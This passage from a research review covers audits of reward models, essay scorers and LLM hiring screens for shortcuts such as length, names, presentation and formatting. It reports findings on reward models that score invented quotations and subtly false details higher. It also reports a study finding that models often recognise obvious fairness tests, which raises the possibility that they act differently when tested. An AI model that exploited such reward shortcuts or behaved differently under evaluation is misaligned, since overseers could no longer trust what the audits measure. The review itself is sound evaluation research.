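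Other studies still find length bias. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, rewrote answers to change their length but not their meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler. They called a pair of answers length-biased if more than half of its edited versions flipped the model's ranking, which happened in 47.4% of 49,861 pairs.

This figure comes from a single small model with 3 billion parameters and doesn't apply to reward models in general. A reward model built on the same base scored 48.6% on a standard test, no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues also selected pairs in which the longer answer had originally won. When two answers have nearly equal scores, almost any rewording can flip their order, so it would help to know how often a paraphrase of the same length does so.

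| Study | What it measures | Texts | Result for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | Average change in score between two rewrites | Film reviews and forum explanations | Much smaller than in naive comparisons |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | How often the longer of two rewrites scores higher | GPT-4o's answers to 100 chatbot questions | 60.1% for reward models, 33.7% for people |
| Kim and colleagues | How often changing the length flips a ranking | Pairs in which the longer answer had won | 47.4% of pairs |
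| Zang and colleagues | Fall in confidence in the better answer | Chat questions with lengthened answers | Significant in 4 of 26 models |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies summarized their data differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite as Reber and colleagues but counted wins instead of averaging scores. If the score differences are normally distributed, the longer version can win 60% of the time with an average advantage of only a quarter of their standard deviation. A reward model can therefore show a small length effect by RATE's measure and still score the longer answer higher far more often than people prefer it.

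The studies also differ in how they lengthen answers. Kim and colleagues tried to add only padding. In the sample from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds specific advice, such as jogging for 30 minutes a day, and uses heavier vocabulary. People and reward models may have been responding to the advice or the vocabulary as much as to the number of words.

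Reber and colleagues are probably right that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, but their results don't show that the bias has disappeared. The gap of 26 percentage points between reward models and people is too large to attribute to a sample of 100 questions, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds length bias in leading reward models.

### Essay scorers in 2024

*Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) applied similar edits to essays. Its graders are now old, but it compares two generations of them on the same edits. The earlier graders were BERT and two related models, trained on thousands of marked essays. The later ones were general language models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which received instructions but no training on marked essays.

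Wang and colleagues based their edits on what five sets of English-test marking criteria have in common. GPT-4 Turbo corrected mistakes and made the language simpler or more complex. Simple programs, which leave less room for unintended changes than a free rewrite, added mistakes and shuffled sentences. The table shows the average change in score, on a 1-to-5 scale, for 1,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers.

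| Edit | BERT | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Add spelling mistakes | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Add subject–verb agreement errors | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Swap words within sentences | −1.26 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Make the language more complex | +0.42 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Make the language simpler | −0.69 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
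| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

BERT's score fell by more than a point when the words within sentences were reordered. This scorer therefore didn't treat essays as a bag of words, although Singla and colleagues had concluded that their own BERT scorer did. But shuffling all the sentences in an essay hardly changed BERT's score. The general language models gave shuffled essays slightly lower scores.

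BERT still agreed with human raters better than GPT-4 did, with a kappa of 0.74 compared with 0.38. An employer or school choosing a grader by agreement alone would have picked BERT, which ignored how an essay was organised. Training GPT-3.5 on 100 marked essays raised its kappa from 0.41 to 0.59. On a second collection of essays, a GPT-3.5 model trained in the same way still gave lower scores to shuffled text.

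The table doesn't show which features matter most, because the edits differ in strength. The spelling edit misspelt 30% of the words in half the sentences, or about 45 words in a 300-word essay. The agreement edit also affected half the sentences, but a sentence has far fewer verbs than words. The fall may be larger for spelling only because that edit introduced more mistakes.

It is also unclear how much each edit should change the score. Wang and colleagues inferred whether scores should rise or fall from the marking criteria, not from new human marks for the edited essays. This matters most for complex language, which raised Llama-3-70B's scores by 1.19 points. In a published example from the second collection, the edit replaces a student's "open my own personal store" with "inaugurate my own boutique". The criteria reward a broad vocabulary, but an examiner might well have preferred the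 student's version.

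## Testing hiring screens with matched candidates

Names are much easier to change than length or tone. A simple program can replace a name throughout a résumé without changing any other word, which avoids the off-target changes that language models make when they rewrite a text. Auditors of hiring screens therefore often compare matched candidates, whose applications are identical except for a name or some other cue.

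Economists developed this method, called a correspondence audit, to study human employers. They answer real job advertisements with made-up applications and count the callbacks. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two influential American experiments. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and reported a gap of 1.6 points.

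Researchers audit a hiring screen by giving matched candidates' applications to the model instead of an employer. Matched candidates have the same qualifications, so qualifications can't explain a difference in their results. Comparing selection rates between groups doesn't rule out that explanation, because the groups' qualifications may differ.

### What a name signals

A consistent difference shows that the screen relies on the name, which is a shortcut because no job requires a particular name. The difference doesn't prove that the screen relies on race or gender, because names signal other things too.

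Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, note that names also suggest social class and how foreign someone is. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that some names signal race more strongly than others, and that its own Hispanic names didn't isolate race. Language models add a complication that human employers don't, because they split text into units called tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) reports that a model's vocabulary can support one name better than another even when the two have matching social associations.

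Auditors can check that a model picks up the race or gender they meant to signal. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues asked their models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. But a model that recognises a name as Black may still be responding to the social class the name suggests.

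The number of names matters as well as the number of résumés. Suppose that callback rates vary from name to name with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, for reasons unrelated to race, and the auditor uses 20 names per group. The choice of names alone then gives the measured gap a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and adding more résumés with the same names doesn't reduce it.

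A result for names may not hold for other cues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes, in a summary of earlier research, that models have made racist decisions based on dialect alone.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an auditor submits n pairs. In b of them, only the White-named applicant gets a callback, and in c of them, only the Black-named applicant does. Pairs with the same decision for both applicants don't affect the gap:

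gap = (b − c) / n

If the true gap is small, its standard error is approximately:

standard error = √(b + c) / n

If 10% of pairs get different decisions, an audit with 500 pairs has 50 such pairs, and the standard error is √50 / 500, or 1.4 percentage points. With 24,000 pairs, it is √2,400 / 24,000, or 0.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the smaller audit can't distinguish a gap of 2.5 points from zero. It would usually miss the 1.6-point gap that Kline and his co-authors found among human employers. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take about 3,000 pairs. A small audit may therefore find "no significant bias" in a screen that discriminates more than those employers did.

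### Which applicants the models favour

Gao and his co-authors ran an audit large enough to detect such gaps. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave 14 language models one applicant at a time and had them answer "yes" or "no" to a callback. They also compared men with women for 13 of the models.

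The table shows six of the models. A positive gap favours White or male applicants, and an asterisk marks a gap that was not distinguishable from zero in the audit.

| Model and release year | Only White-named applicant called back | Only Black-named applicant called back | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
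| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b, 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured applicants with Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps were too small to remain clear after a correction for testing many models.

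A gap in percentage points can understate a disparity when the callback rate is low. Claude 3 Haiku called back only about 25% of applicants, with a gap of 5.8 points between women and men. It therefore called back roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed an older bias towards White and male applicants. This is plausible, but their only evidence of the older bias comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, which called back 91% of all applicants. Gaebler and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 favoured women and racial minorities. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model's age.

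Gaebler and colleagues used a public records request to obtain real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, and studied the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, changing names, titles and pronouns and choosing a college at random. They then had eight language models rate the applicants from 1 to 5 based on the résumés and interview transcripts.

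The models generally rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above White ones. The differences were roughly 0.2 standard deviations or less. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Other audits have found different patterns. Brookings describes a test of résumé search based on language models, which favored White-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women. An auditor who compared only Black and White averages could have missed both effects. The choice of outcome to measure also matters, since the models in *Quantifying Gender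 Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were more likely to hire women but recommended paying them less.

### Fair in simple tests, biased in realistic ones

Earlier studies had found that a short instruction not to discriminate could remove the bias in matched-candidate tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began by reproducing that result. They told language models to screen candidates, added one of four anti-bias instructions, and compared interview rates for applications that differed in race or gender. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

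They then kept the instructions and made the prompt more like one a real employer might use. Some versions gave the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

Adding details from Meta's careers page alone produced race gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models answered only yes or no. In Mistral Small, an open-weight model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason first removed the measurable gap, but it returned when they were also told to be highly selective. An employer who ran only the simple test would have been falsely reassured.

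Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's page caused the bias. They deleted those phrases, but gaps of similar size remained. They also found bias in the same direction with text from General Motors and Palantir, so the cause is still unclear.

Selectivity may matter partly because a name can change only close decisions. Suppose a model's ratings follow a normal distribution and a Black-sounding name raises a candidate's rating by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the model accepts half of the candidates with White-sounding names, it accepts 4 percentage points more of those with Black-sounding names. If it accepts 98%, the difference is only about 0.4 points, although the name raises ratings by the same amount. In the highly selective setting, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older Claude model instead. As with selection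 rates, an audit should therefore use the employer's real cut-off and report how many candidates the screen accepts.

Models may also detect simple tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked five newer models what an obvious matched-candidate comparison was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias. The rate was only 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. If models answer more carefully when they detect a test, company details might weaken that effect by making the prompt look real.

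However, disguise alone didn't produce bias in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic gap after correction for multiple tests. To check that their method could detect a gap, they planted known disparities in the triage rankings. It recovered 0.48 of a planted shift of 0.50 positions but couldn't reliably detect shifts of 0.10 or less.

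The study's models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, may be less biased than the ones Karvonen and Marks tested. But its prompts were minimal, so it doesn't show how the newer models would respond to a real company's details and selection rules.

### Cues that remain without a name

A screen that deletes names before scoring automatically passes every name-swap test. To find out whether other details could produce the same bias, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership of a college's alumni technology network. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with two mostly White ones in the same regions, Georgetown and Emory. They considered all four broadly comparable in academic standing.

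The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and focus, so race may not be the only reason. Editing the models' internal activations reduced the gap, which is the best evidence that race matters.

Removing names and pronouns from the real teaching applications had little effect on differences in selection rates either. Gaebler and colleagues found that the models could still infer applicants' demographics accurately. That doesn't show that the models used this information, though, and the groups may also have differed in qualifications.

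In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested separately whether models can infer a candidate's background and whether they rely on it when scoring. They wrote 620 résumés without names and with identical language skills. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a section on interests and community activities, which could hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. When asked to guess the background, open-weight models were right about 76% of the time, and every time when the cues were obvious. But when models scored the résumés for a job, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

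### Formats that create or hide a gap

The same study also produced a false alarm. In one test, Chen and Xiao showed nine models two résumés at a time and made them choose one. The models mostly picked whichever came first, and minority candidates appeared to have an impact ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

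Allowing ties can also hide a model's reliance on a feature. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study tied every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a hobby. These ties don't show whether a name would change the model's choice between two different candidates with similar merits, which is the choice a recruiter usually faces.

To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank four candidates of different quality. Across many such groups, names from each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position on the list. Candidates gained 0.11 positions on average just from being listed first, an effect at least comparable to any demographic gap in the rankings.

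A screen can also pass a name test because it responds to few differences of any kind between résumés. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built a test that can reveal this. They made résumés that met the requirements of 186 real job descriptions, then paired them with versions that lacked one to three required qualifications or had added preferred ones. A good screen should choose the better candidate in each pair. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different demographic signals, for which the right answer was to choose neither.

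| Model, software engineering jobs | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 37% |

On equal candidates alone, Llama-3.3-70B looks slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4, but it chose neither candidate in 26% of the pairs where one was clearly better. Gemma usually picked someone even when there was no reason to prefer either candidate.

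When the researchers made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, several selected White men least often, while GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. The models' accuracy in identifying the better candidate fell by an average of 9 percentage points when the researchers used real résumés from an internet forum.

Pass/fail answers have a similar weakness. *Can AI Judge You?* reports little or no name bias in its four models, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes. But in the same experiment, pass/fail answers generally reflected changes in qualifications less well than numerical scores did. If a pass/fail answer stays the same when a candidate loses a relevant qualification, getting the same answer after changing the name is only weak evidence against name bias.

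### Different decisions behind equal averages

The near-zero race gap for GPT-oss-120b conceals many decisions that changed with the applicant's name, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out. The model called back about 13% of applicants, including roughly 3,100 with White names. In 1,382 of those cases, or around 44%, it rejected an identical applicant with a Black name. In 1,421 other pairs, it called back only the Black-named applicant.

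The names may not have caused those changes. Gao and colleagues used a setting that makes models choose the most probable word each time, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that this setting doesn't guarantee identical output. An auditor needs to submit each application twice with the same name and see how often the decision changes.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly one million résumé summaries. Four language models summarised made-up résumés for real job advertisements, and each summary had three factual sentences and one evaluative sentence. The researchers gave each résumé eight names in turn, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and ran every version twice.

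On average, the summaries for different groups differed by less than one token in length and by no more than 0.01 in sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1. Individual summaries could still change noticeably with the name. For one chief executive's job, the version with an Asian woman's name described an "ability to direct staff", while the version with a Black man's name presented staff management as something he did. A classifier that measures how active and self-directed a person sounds scored the first 0.08 and the second 0.90.

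Two language models then scored each candidate's fit for the job from 1 to 10. Some scores were based on the original résumé, some on only the evaluative sentence, and some on the whole summary. The table shows how often the scores for a candidate's eight versions differed by at least two points, and how often two versions scored on opposite sides of a cut-off at 6.

| Judge | Text judged | Spread of at least two points | Different decisions |
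|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

With the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. With only the evaluative sentence, GPT-4o-mini's scores did not consistently favor any group, but they varied more for the same candidate, which a comparison of group averages would have missed.

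The reruns suggest that names caused only part of the instability. When changing the name caused an unusually large shift in the wording of the evaluative sentence, rerunning the same name also caused one in 72% to 88% of cases. Without the reruns, the researchers could easily have blamed the names for all of it. An employer could also use reruns to find candidates whose results are unreliable and send them to a human recruiter, without knowing anyone's race or gender.

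### Presentation instead of qualifications

The same matching method works for shortcuts unrelated to demographics. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao kept candidates' qualifications fixed and changed how their résumés presented them. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI-style prose, and one with the kind of layout errors software makes when extracting text from a file. A program rejected any version that lost required facts or added relevant skills.

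Small open-weight models scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared the two scores in every pair of candidates for the same occupation, then checked whether the result changed when both résumés used another form.

| Screen | Scored the stronger candidate higher | Result changed with presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
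| BM25, a keyword-matching formula | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Even the most accurate screen changed 29.6% of its results. Stability alone isn't enough either, since the keyword formula rarely changed its results but identified the stronger candidate less than half the time.

Under the study's definition, the 29.6% includes changes from a tie to a preference as well as reversals. Some pairs also contained equally qualified candidates, whose order could easily change without any harm. Like the Reward Auditor test, this one can't detect a simple bonus for polished prose, because both résumés in a pair change form together. To measure that bonus, an auditor would have to polish only one candidate's résumé.

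For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common and had several language models write their own versions. The same models then acted as recruiters. After controlling for content quality, Xu and colleagues report that the bias towards a model's own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82% across major models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the recruiter's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

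GPT-4o strongly preferred its own résumés to human ones but did not consistently prefer them to résumés by other language models. It may have been favoring a style that many such models share, so "self-preference" may not be the best description of this shortcut for every model. Telling the models to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining their votes with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%.

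### Audits of commercial products

Most of these experiments use general language models with prompts that researchers wrote. Public matched-candidate audits of the products employers buy are harder to find, and vendors' reports often leave important questions unanswered.

Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* page reports results for its automated interviewer, with 119 applicants in each combination of race and gender. The lowest impact ratio is 0.939, which passes the four-fifths test. The published ratios imply that 82 of 119 applicants scored well enough in the best group and 77 of 119 in the worst. If these were separate random samples, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 0.79 to 1.12. The uncertainty would be smaller if the same interviews had been presented under different identities. BABL AI's audit letter, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), warns that limitations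 of the testing setup affect the conclusions.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, presents a matched-candidate method. They tested it on invented candidates, using a ranking system typical of commercial products rather than a deployed one. They ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs, then added cues about gender, age, residence, language or disability. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four needed further investigation and none failed.

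In one of the passing checks, adding a cue changed more of the shortlist than the pass suggests. It moved at most 3.2% of candidates into or out of the top ten, below the limit of 5%. But only ten of the 100 candidates could be shortlisted, so a rate of 3.2% means that about 16% of the shortlisted candidates lost their places. Testing a neutral addition of similar length would have shown how much of this came from the demographic cue and how much from any change to the text.

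The largest recent study of a commercial screen compared selection rates instead of matched candidates. It covered Pymetrics, which assesses applicants through online games. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's own analysis pooled all employers and jobs and found no disparity large enough to raise legal concerns. The Stanford-led team behind the study analyzed 4 million applications to 156 employers without pooling them and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the system disadvantaged their racial group, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

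Pymetrics scores how people play games, so changing candidates' names would probably reveal nothing about it. A matched audit would have to alter the recorded play, and the auditor would first need to know which patterns of play the model scores highly and which of those differ between groups.

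## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has listed

An auditor can test a scoring model by swapping names or adding padding only after deciding that names or padding might matter. If the model passes tests for ten features, the tests show that it doesn't rely on those ten, at least on the inputs tested, but not whether it relies on others. Attribution scores don't remove this limit, because it is hard to recognise a shortcut in them without knowing what to look for.

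In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family that led a standard benchmark at the time. They first tested seven formatting features over a broad mix of prompts. Bold text raised the average score by 0.39 points, and lists made almost no difference (+0.02). Italics, exclamation marks, links, emojis and affirmative openings such as "Sure" all lowered it. An auditor who tested only these features would have reported a mild preference for bold text but missed that the model also scores many answers higher when there are three spaces between words instead of one. Wang and colleagues found this by having a language model propose features to test.

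### How the search works

The search runs separately for each topic, such as opinions on political figures:

1. Have six language models of different sizes answer prompts on the topic, and score the answers with the reward model.
2. Show a language model several answers to the same prompt with their scores, and ask which features go with high scores.
3. Have another language model add each proposed feature to existing answers and change as little else as possible.
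4. Measure how much the feature raises the reward and how often an LLM judge prefers the edited answer.
5. Keep the most promising candidates, ask for four variations on each, and return to step 3.
6. Test the finalists on new prompts with three different rewriters.

In step 2, the researchers reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appeared to be the worst. They then asked the language model what the answers that now had low scores had in common, which steers it towards faults. They didn't mention reward model biases, because the language model might have repeated those described in its training data.

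The search keeps or drops each candidate feature A based on two numbers. R(A) is the average treatment effect of A on the reward. J(A) is the share of comparisons in which the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 standing in for human raters, prefers the answer with A, counting a tie as half a win. A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5.

The selection favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both reward increase, where higher is better, and win rate in the judge's comparisons, where lower is better. Suppose one feature raises the reward by 2.0 and wins 30% of comparisons, and another raises it by 1.0 and wins 5%. Both stay, because the first raises the reward more and the second wins less often. A third that raises the reward by 0.8 and wins 40% is worse than the first on both measures, so it is dropped first. The main runs tested 320 candidates per topic over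 five rounds.

The triple spaces grew out of a different guess. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed typing errors as a feature, and later rounds varied that idea:

| Proposed feature, in order | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
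| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised the first two features, so a search that stopped at its first guess would have dropped this line of inquiry.

### Ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Across 20 topics, 17 candidates passed validation and a manual check, and they all came from seven of the topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows six of these 10, with the range across the three rewriters.

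| Topic | Added feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political figures | Three spaces between words | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from an official or agency | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| The model's consciousness | Explanations of terms in brackets | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26% to 39% |
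| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to +2.08 | 11% to 55% |

The triple-space result is the easiest to interpret because the edit adds no words. Most of the other edits add a phrase or a sentence, and in the published examples the original answer is often a short refusal such as "I can't help with that." Almost any addition to an answer that short might raise the reward model's score. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead would show how much of the gain comes from the feature itself.

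To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each edited answer with the original instead of rewriting it twice. Any incidental improvement that all three rewriters made would therefore be attributed to the feature. However, the rewriters were told to leave existing mistakes alone, and GPT-5 mini rated most edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target feature.

The last row of the table is less convincing than the others because only one of the three rewriters, GPT-5 mini, produced edits that raised the reward and that the judge usually disliked. Claude Haiku 4.5's edits also raised the reward, but the judge slightly preferred them to the originals. The judge strongly disliked Grok 4.1 Fast's edits, but those didn't raise the reward. The feature passed because the final test checks the reward model and the judge separately, and each check needs supporting results from only two of the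 three rewriters.

The search had proposed invented quotations, which the researchers recognised as a special case of a broader problem. They then wrote a more general feature by hand, covering specific, subtly false details about an event that never happened. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the judge preferred the embellished answers only 15.6% of the time.

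### Shortcuts that depend on the topic

Lists had almost no effect over the broad mix of prompts, but they raised the reward by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. If one prompt in 20 asks for a how-to guide and lists have no effect elsewhere, this adds only about 0.12 to the overall average, which is within the broad test's margin of error of 0.14. The preference may not be a shortcut, since numbered steps suit instructions, but the average would have hidden a real shortcut too.

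The effect of triple spaces depended heavily on the topic. They raised the reward by 2.37 points for questions about conspiracy theories and by 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but lowered it by 2.20 for Python debugging, 2.34 for scientific explanations and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics is only +0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have missed these effects.

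Searching by topic avoids this, but the researchers wrote the list of topics, and a language model wrote the prompts. The search would miss a shortcut that appears only in legal advice or translation, because neither is on the list.

### Planted biases and a flat search

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward affirmative openings, section headings and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the feature appeared, used a second copy of the model with a matching penalty as the judge, and added random noise to both. They checked only whether the language model proposed the planted feature in step 2.

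The language model could still name the planted features when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that it was partly naming features that stood out anyway, whatever the scores. An auditor would probably think of all three planted features without help, so the test gives little information about how well the language model finds unusual ones.

Success depended heavily on how common the feature was among the sampled answers. The language model did best when many answers had the feature and many lacked it, and worst when nearly all or nearly none had it. Each point on the published curves comes from only ten trials. Eight successes, for example, would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

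Later rounds can partly make up for this weakness. A check found no triple spaces in the sampled answers, yet the search reached them by varying an earlier idea. The researchers also compared searches with the same total of 320 candidates, spread over five rounds, three rounds or one. Five rounds did best and one round did worst, but the researchers ran each version only once and only six topics produced any results, so the advantage is tentative.

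### Shortcuts written as code

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model writes each proposed shortcut as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "never" or "no" in a sentence. A program can then run that line on every training example with almost no computation.

The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. GPT-4o saw examples without their labels and proposed 625 rules. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data identified 10 that were associated with a particular label.

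To test whether a classifier used these features, GPT-4o edited sentence pairs to remove them without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the feature was gone, and another language model labeled the edited pair without seeing the original label. A feature passed if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label significantly and by more than 3 percentage points.

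Nine of the 10 features passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with the same training data. Three rules involving words such as "no" and "never" affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Analyzing the training data alone could not have revealed this difference.

One human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments. The edit had removed the feature in 98 cases and preserved the correct label in 94. Five of the six label errors were among the 50 MNLI edits, a rate of 10%. A classifier should change its prediction when the correct label changes, so these errors could inflate the measured effects. If BERT completely changed its prediction on 10% of the pairs for this reason, the average probability would fall by up to 10 points, and the measured effects were only 7 to 15 points. The true error is probably much smaller, because the MNLI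 errors the reviewer found were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and RoBERTa's predictions barely changed on some of the same edits.

The models may use the one feature that failed the test for both classifiers. It combined words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second, and it had the strongest association with a label of the 10 features. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for two of the features that passed for BERT. But only 27 edited pairs were usable, and Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 34%, so it would miss an effect of the size they measured about two times in three. They consider the result consistent with a feature that the models don't use, but it is just as consistent with a test that was too small.

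For the online comments, the search found that classifiers associated racial, religious and sexual identity terms with toxicity, but it missed "male" and "female". It also listed insults such as "idiot" as shortcuts. A toxicity classifier presumably should respond to insults, so someone still has to review the list.

The researchers also ran the first half of the method on RewardBench 2, a set of preference data for testing reward models. Apologetic wording was associated with the preferred answers to safety questions, and in another part of the data, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected. They didn't test any reward model on these features, so the results are only associations. In one part of the data, none of 95 candidates survived, and the researchers can't tell whether that part contains no shortcuts or only ones that their rules can't express.

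### Learning from the reward model's reactions

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's choices. The explainer receives two answers, along with which one scored higher, and might propose that the reward model favours bullet points. A rewriter then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the explanation succeeds, and further training makes the explainer more likely to produce similar explanations.

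After this training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. Any change in the right direction counts, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the explanations would pass by chance.

From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six potential shortcuts:

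- padding
- formal, expert-sounding wording
- repeating details from the user's question
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive wording
- precise-sounding estimates of uncertainty

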